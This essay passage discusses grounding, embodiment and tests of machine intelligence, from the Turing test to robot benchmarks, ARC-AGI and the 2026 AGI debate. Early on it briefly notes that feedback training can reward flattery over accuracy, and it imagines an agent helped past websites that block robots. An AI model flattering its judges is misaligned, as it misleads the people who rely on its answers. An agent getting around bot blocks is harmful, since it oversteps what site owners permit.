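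Training on human feedback may provide such a history. People reward a model for answers that fit the facts, so training favours inner states that track the facts. On this account, a model doesn't need pictures, and pictures alone wouldn't be enough. A model that has learned to match photographs with captions has found patterns across two kinds of data, but this doesn't by itself make either kind refer to anything outside the data.

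A difficulty is that people reward answers they believe or like, which aren't always true. If flattery earns the same reward as accuracy, training shapes the model to track its judges' opinions. The account is more convincing for tasks where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as writing a program that runs. The paper explicitly doesn't address whether language models understand anything, so Searle could accept its conclusion and still deny that they do.

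In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) say that anything is intelligent if it has goals, predicts what will happen, understands causes, and learns from experience. They think a system can make predictions without grounding, but that the other three abilities require consistent feedback from something outside the symbols. That feedback can be digital, such as whether a program crashes, which doesn't depend on what its author expected.

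They imagine an agent on the internet that must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It writes software, sells it, and compares which products bring in the most. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block robots, but contributes no ideas. If such an agent succeeded, it would have learned what works from results rather than from descriptions, and without a body.

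Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends on the definition of intelligence. They argue that their four abilities satisfy five established definitions, but someone who counts packing a suitcase as intelligence would want a fifth. They admit that a body may be the only practical way to get good physical intuition, but argue that intelligence doesn't require such intuition.

Ma and Narayanan also cite Jones and Bergen's experiment as proof that a system can imitate human conversation through ungrounded prediction alone. This would support critics of the Turing test, who say that a machine without grounding can pass. But the chatbots in that experiment had been trained on human feedback, which they treat elsewhere as a form of grounding. By Ma and Narayanan's own standard, the experiment doesn't show what an ungrounded system can do.

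### Mathematics as a hard case

If abstract thought depends on sensory experience, a system without that experience should show weaknesses in mathematics. The most persuasive case for grounding predicted that such a system could apply existing abstractions but would struggle to produce new ones.

In 2026, AI systems built on language models proved major open problems in mathematics. Many of the proofs were machine-checked, which means that a program called a proof checker had confirmed every step. A simple example shows what this involves. To prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number:

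1. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2*m* and 2*n*.
2. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, the sum is twice a whole number, and so it is even.

The checker compares each line of the proof with the definitions and a fixed list of permitted moves. It accepts the proof only if nothing is missing. A child might see the same fact by sorting socks into pairs, but checking the proof doesn't require handling physical objects.

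Proving open problems is stronger evidence of abstract thought than any win rate in the imitation game. An interrogator may choose a witness because it uses slang, which has no effect on whether a proof checker accepts a proof. The systems also could not have copied their answers, because nobody had published solutions to these problems. If a concept is the capacity to group things of a kind and reason about them, then a system that proves something new about a kind of mathematical object plausibly has the concept of that object.

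Even if the systems were only manipulating symbols that meant nothing to them, as a critic can still argue, this did not stop them from reasoning about abstract things or finding arguments that no human had found.

It is harder to know what these systems had in place of bodily experience. Many current models have learned from images, and the proofs don't show how much that helped. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepts its work. Ma and Narayanan would call this grounding, because the checker's result doesn't depend on what the model predicts. So the results don't prove that words alone are enough, but they are strong evidence against the claim that a reasoner must have handled objects or moved about, because learning from a proof checker involves neither.

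Mathematics also suits a system of this kind unusually well, because definitions and rules settle whether a proof works, while no program can check whether a punishment was fair or a promise still binds. People also chose the problems, so proving a famous conjecture doesn't show that a system would have thought of the question. Experience of shapes and movements might help most in thinking of such questions.

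### Learning from people who had senses

Harnad attributes ChatGPT's success to training on text written by people who could see, touch and move, and the same explanation serves as a reply here. It is clearly true as an account of where the information in the text came from. The colour wheel emerges from word counts because writers could see colours, and the mathematicians whose work the models were trained on could count on their fingers and draw on paper.

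Piantadosi and Hill draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They compare text to the movements of the moon. Physicists can work out how gravity behaves from those movements because gravity produces them. Human concepts similarly produce text, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts. On this view, a model could acquire real concepts because the people who wrote its training text had grounded ones. Harnad thinks the writers' grounding explains how a model manages without real concepts.

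Harnad's reply also drops the original argument's requirement that the learner itself sense and move. It requires only that somebody did so in the past. If text can convey the results of that experience well enough for a model to prove new theorems, the model doesn't need the experience to have that ability.

Harnad would answer, as he did about blind people, that human learners always have some experience of their own to connect with new words. People do differ from the model in this way, but he now needs a separate argument to show that the difference matters for reasoning.

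The reply usefully predicts that models should be weakest where people leave their experience out of their writing. The poor ratings for movement in Xu and colleagues' study fit this prediction well. New proofs fit it less well because they go beyond anything in the text, although they start from ideas that people wrote down.

Critics can also reply that the best models succeed because they use images as well as words. They may be right, but camera images involve no grasping, crawling or walking, so critics who make this argument give up the claim that abstract thought must grow out of a learner's own movement.

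Defenders of the models also can't cite the achievements of a model trained on images as evidence that text alone is enough. The evidence from text-only models is older and more limited: BERT's rough map of the colours, GPT-3's handling of spatial directions, and the ratings that GPT-3.5 and PaLM gave for how words feel.

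## Would harder tasks or a robot body make a better test?

If a machine can pass as human in conversation and still leave people unsure whether it understands anything, a different test might give a clearer answer. In October 2025, researchers met at the Royal Society in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper and broadly agreed that it was time to retire his test. According to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, many of them thought the problem lay with the human judges. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, since "it's incredibly easy to fool people". The philosopher Peter Millican thought ELIZA had already undermined the test by showing how easily people are fooled, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models exploit the same weakness.

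Others thought people had taken Turing's paper too seriously. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote it quickly, enjoyed reading the punchier parts aloud, and regarded it as propaganda. She said passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that this one's should be fairly short.

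Dillon also described language models as machines that predict the most obvious next thing, which is hard to reconcile with proofs that no mathematician had found. The complaint about judges is stronger because it matches what happened in the San Diego games. But it is an objection to easy conversations more than to Turing's idea, and more inventive interrogators would partly answer it. Some critics want a bigger change, such as making the machine act in the physical world or giving it tasks so hard or so new that charming a judge wouldn't help.

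### Adding a body, and then a brain

In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad discusses three levels of test with ChatGPT and Claude. To pass T2, a machine must be able to do anything in writing that a person can. T3 adds what people can do with the things their words refer to, so a machine that can discuss mushrooms must also be able to find and pick the edible ones. T4 also requires the machine's brain, or its substitute for one, to work like a person's. Harnad wants the machine to keep this up for a lifetime, so even the 15-minute San Diego games were a tiny sample of T2.

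T3 would let an examiner check the link between words and things that Harnad thinks language models lack. Passing it would also be stronger evidence of intelligence, because a machine can learn to describe mushroom picking well from other people's writing more easily than it can learn to pick mushrooms.

But a robot can also borrow skills. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday tasks for robots explains how they learn to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Somebody operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Harnad says language models "cheat" by using text from people who could see and touch. A robot that copies a person's movements borrows that person's skill in much the same way. Harnad could answer that this robot at least handles the key itself. But to rule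 out borrowing, an examiner would have to look at how the robot learned as well as what it can do.

T4 adds evidence about whether a machine is built like us. Searle mentioned this sort of evidence when he explained why people credit apes and dogs with minds. Harnad thinks it brings the case for a machine's mind closer to the case for another person's, provided that nothing could pass T3 for a lifetime without sharing some of our inner workings. Nobody knows whether that is true. If it is false, T4 would exclude Block's intelligent Martians just for having unfamiliar brains.

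Harnad's main concern in this exchange is whether machines feel anything, which is a separate question from whether they are intelligent, but one of his points bears on both. He says people never evolved "cheater protections" against non-human conversation partners, because only humans have been able to hold a conversation for as long as language has existed. This would explain why Hall finds people so easy to fool.

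In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which experimenters compare an artificial animal's behaviour with that of the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce such skills and added language very late, so Zador and colleagues expect the older skills to be a good foundation for later ones such as language. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a post from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, similarly argues that fluent language is not enough for intelligence.

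Such a test would give animals credit for what they can do, and it could have levels, which French found missing from Turing's. But we would learn little from it about abstract thought. A perfect artificial squirrel would not understand promises. A machine's failure to act like a squirrel would be evidence that it doesn't understand promises only if understanding them required skills like a squirrel's, and the theories of child development didn't establish this.

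### Intelligent people who would fail

The physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed for much of his life and communicated through text and a speech synthesiser, so he would have failed T3. In the *Nature* Comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use his case to argue that intelligence doesn't require motor abilities.

The comparison with a language model has limits. Will Conner, in a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Hawking was an embodied human who pursued his own goals with the help of technology. Conner thinks people who insist on embodiment usually mean that a mind has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did that, since he could see and hear, and he could walk until his illness took hold in his twenties. Even the children with spinal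 muscular atrophy who had never moved about on their own could see the room they were in.

So the disability objection defeats the claim that intelligence requires passing a bodily test, but it leaves open whether a mind needs some kind of perception. A defender of T3 can give up that claim, as Turing did for his own test, and treat only passes as evidence of intelligence. But the defender then can't excuse Hawking for failing while treating a robot's failure to load a dishwasher as proof that it has no mind.

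There is one fair reason to treat the two cases differently. Doctors knew that Hawking's inability to load a dishwasher had nothing to do with how well he thought, but when a robot drops a plate, the fault may lie in its plan, its camera or its grip. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but the same sort of model could complete real tasks when it supervised an already trained controller. Failure at direct joint control is therefore poor evidence about a model's intelligence.

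### Language models in charge of robots

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, in a different scene each time, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

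OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

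Tests on real robots give similarly mixed results. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope, and it spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Robots still tend to struggle with soft objects, tools and complicated contact.

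Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that sells robot evaluations, tracked five sets of tasks. The share that the best available system could do reliably, meaning at least four times in five, rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

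Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is a problem for Harnad's prediction that a language model would be useless to a robot that had not already learned roughly a thousand categories by acting on things. GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice runs and its own notes. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that its predecessor painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after five tries. These models evidently could use what they had learned before they had a body. Harnad can still say that they learned some of it from images, and that being useful to a robot is not the same as having meaning.

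The models' pattern of successes is also the reverse of a child's. Toddlers can put socks in a drum years before they can add on an abacus. If abstract skills depended on physical ones, a system that can't handle a sock should also have trouble adding. Even if the models learned to add from people who had handled socks, as a critic might reply, they would still have skipped the physical stage, which the critic said was impossible.

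No robot is close to passing T3, and a humanoid that behaves like a person for a lifetime is a distant goal even at the current pace of progress. For now, robot tests mainly provide evidence about particular skills.

### A score over every possible task

Other critics kept the machine behind its screen and changed what it has to do. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whether person, animal or program, without comparing it to a human. In 2007 they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

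Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a video game returns pictures and points.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
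- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. A simple game needs a short program and a complicated one needs a long program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could run.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

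Suppose there were only two environments, a button game that takes 3 bits to describe and a maze that takes 6. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that plays the button game perfectly but never solves the maze scores 0.125. An agent that earns 0.8 in the button game and always solves the maze scores 0.1 + 0.016, or about 0.116. The first agent scores higher, although many people would call the second more intelligent.

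Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted agents to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Because the sum includes all possible environments, an agent has to do well in a great many of them to get a high score. But nobody can calculate the score, because mathematicians have proved that no program can work out K for every environment. In practice, a tester has to pick a sample of environments. K also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for mazes would make the maze's program shorter than the button game's, and the second agent might then score higher than the first.

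Even as an ideal, the formula shows what a scale of intelligence could look like without the faults of the win rate. A machine gains nothing by pretending to be bad at arithmetic or by using slang, and the result doesn't depend on a judge's idea of what a human is like. The machine doesn't need a body, since an environment can consist entirely of symbols. Block would still object that, because only rewards count, a large enough table of stored actions could score as well as an agent that thinks.

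### How quickly a system learns something new

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task isn't the same as intelligence, because a developer can make a system good at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training examples or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If one person needs three hands to learn a new card game and another needs three thousand to play it equally well, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

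He designed a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test this. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, which require only the core knowledge that Spelke thinks infants start with.

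*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand for planning moves.

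*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games, again with the special software. In the separate contest for teams, the top scores were 72.56% on the games and 91.25% on the second set of grid puzzles, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%.

Memory changes how well a model can think about a problem, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is different from the persona effect in the imitation game, where new instructions doubled a model's win rate by changing how it came across. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an even larger jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. A person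 who had to forget their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can do, though anyone who quotes a score should say which software produced it.

A more serious doubt is that the comparison with people counts only actions within the game, although Astra had read more than any human before its first move. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, so on a strict reading Astra may be much less efficient than its few actions suggest. The foundation tries to limit the advantage of earlier experience by using unfamiliar games and keeping some private. That rules out memorised solutions, but it can't remove the benefit of having practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

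Astra's result is still better evidence of intelligence than a win in a chat, because being likeable or using slang doesn't help a player in the games. The result is also evidence against the prediction that a system without bodily experience would be stuck with old abstractions, because the model had to form new ones for each game and did so without physically pushing or carrying anything. The model may well have relied on what it had learned from images.

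### Has a machine already shown general intelligence?

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues think the argument over a single best test is unnecessary. Chen is the lead author of the Comment, which he wrote with Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (a different Bergen from Jones's co-author). They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They want to judge machines the way people judge one another, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the head, and with more confidence as the evidence builds up.

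Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The first level requires a system to read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The second requires achievements like gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued that leading language models had reached the first two levels, and that this is more than anyone asks of a human being. Models have since begun to reach the third by solving major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's report on the puzzle games mentions one of these proofs, that of the cycle double cover conjecture.

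Some critics object that models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would happily call an alien intelligent if they knew it only through radio messages, or a brain kept alive in a vat. They think critics demand a body only when the candidate is a machine. Harnad would answer that nobody should trust such intuitions, since people never evolved protection against a talking machine. Daniel Story, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, found an inconsistency in the Comment, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do but dismisses bodily skills as a human-centred demand. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, but working out how to get a wet sheet into a washing machine seems to be at least partly cognitive.

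They also address the objections that models understand only words and that they have no picture of the physical world. They answer the second by saying that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. If a system can say what would happen to a cake if someone forgot the eggs or left it in the oven overnight, it has a model of baking. This is a reasonable standard for knowledge, and an interrogator can check it by text. Ali Hasan notes in the same discussion that it conflicts with Searle's Chinese room, which the Comment doesn't discuss. The man in the room could answer questions about cakes without understanding them.

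Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about whether it matters that models need vast amounts of data. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet would say that the quicker learner is more intelligent. A chess result can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by "intelligent".

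### The replies

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the evidence. He says that defining intelligence by the tasks it lets people do is like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include fool's gold. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols, so they only simulate this capacity, no matter how well they perform. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks are still tricks when they improve, because everybody knows that the methods aren't magic.

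The comparison fails because the magician only appears to saw his assistant in half, whereas a machine that proves a theorem has actually proved it, and mathematicians can build on the result. If a simulation of reasoning gets from true premises to new conclusions as reliably as reasoning does, Feser has to explain what real reasoning adds. One reader of his post asked whether there was any behaviour that he thought computers would never manage. Another replied that this missed the point, since no performance could amount to thinking. If that is Feser's view, he would reject any test of behaviour, with or without a robot.

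In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that scientists don't fully know how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but they built language models and know that these work by predicting text. On this view, prediction is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand. But "it predicts the next word" explains very little about how a model finds a proof. To predict the last line of a new proof, a system has to do something that leads to the right line, and researchers are still working out what that is. Explanations in terms of prediction and reasoning may both be true, as Moor said of Stalker's computational procedures.

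The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better version of the argument on Daily Nous. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know the shop also stocks imitation fruit. Likewise, behaviour that is good evidence of thought in a person may be weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce such behaviour. Maudlin is right that this isn't prejudice. But a shopper who suspects a fake can cut the apple open or plant its seeds, and each check the apple passes makes the suspicion less reasonable. New proofs and unfamiliar games can check a machine in the same way. Maudlin would not accept any number of these checks on their own, because he thinks Block's lookup table shows that output alone can never be enough. Shieber's calculations show that nobody could build the table, but they don't rule out every other unintelligent method.

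In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that Chen and colleagues lowered the bar. Legg and Hutter's definition called for success across a wide range of environments, but developers can train a model for a particular benchmark. They also describe a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

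That evidence is useful because it concerns how models handle uncertainty, which a list of correct answers may not show. Other parts of the reply are now out of date. It dismissed AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions that mostly recombined known techniques, and it asked for evidence that models can cope with new situations. The major proofs and the ARC games, which supply some of that evidence, came later that year.

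In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Comment's conclusion rests on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism has no reason to accept the conclusion, however many levels of evidence the models reach.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense but not another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly argue against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a combination of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person has. GPT-6.2 Astra fits this description well, since it can master a game that nobody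 has explained to it but can't get a sock into a washing machine.
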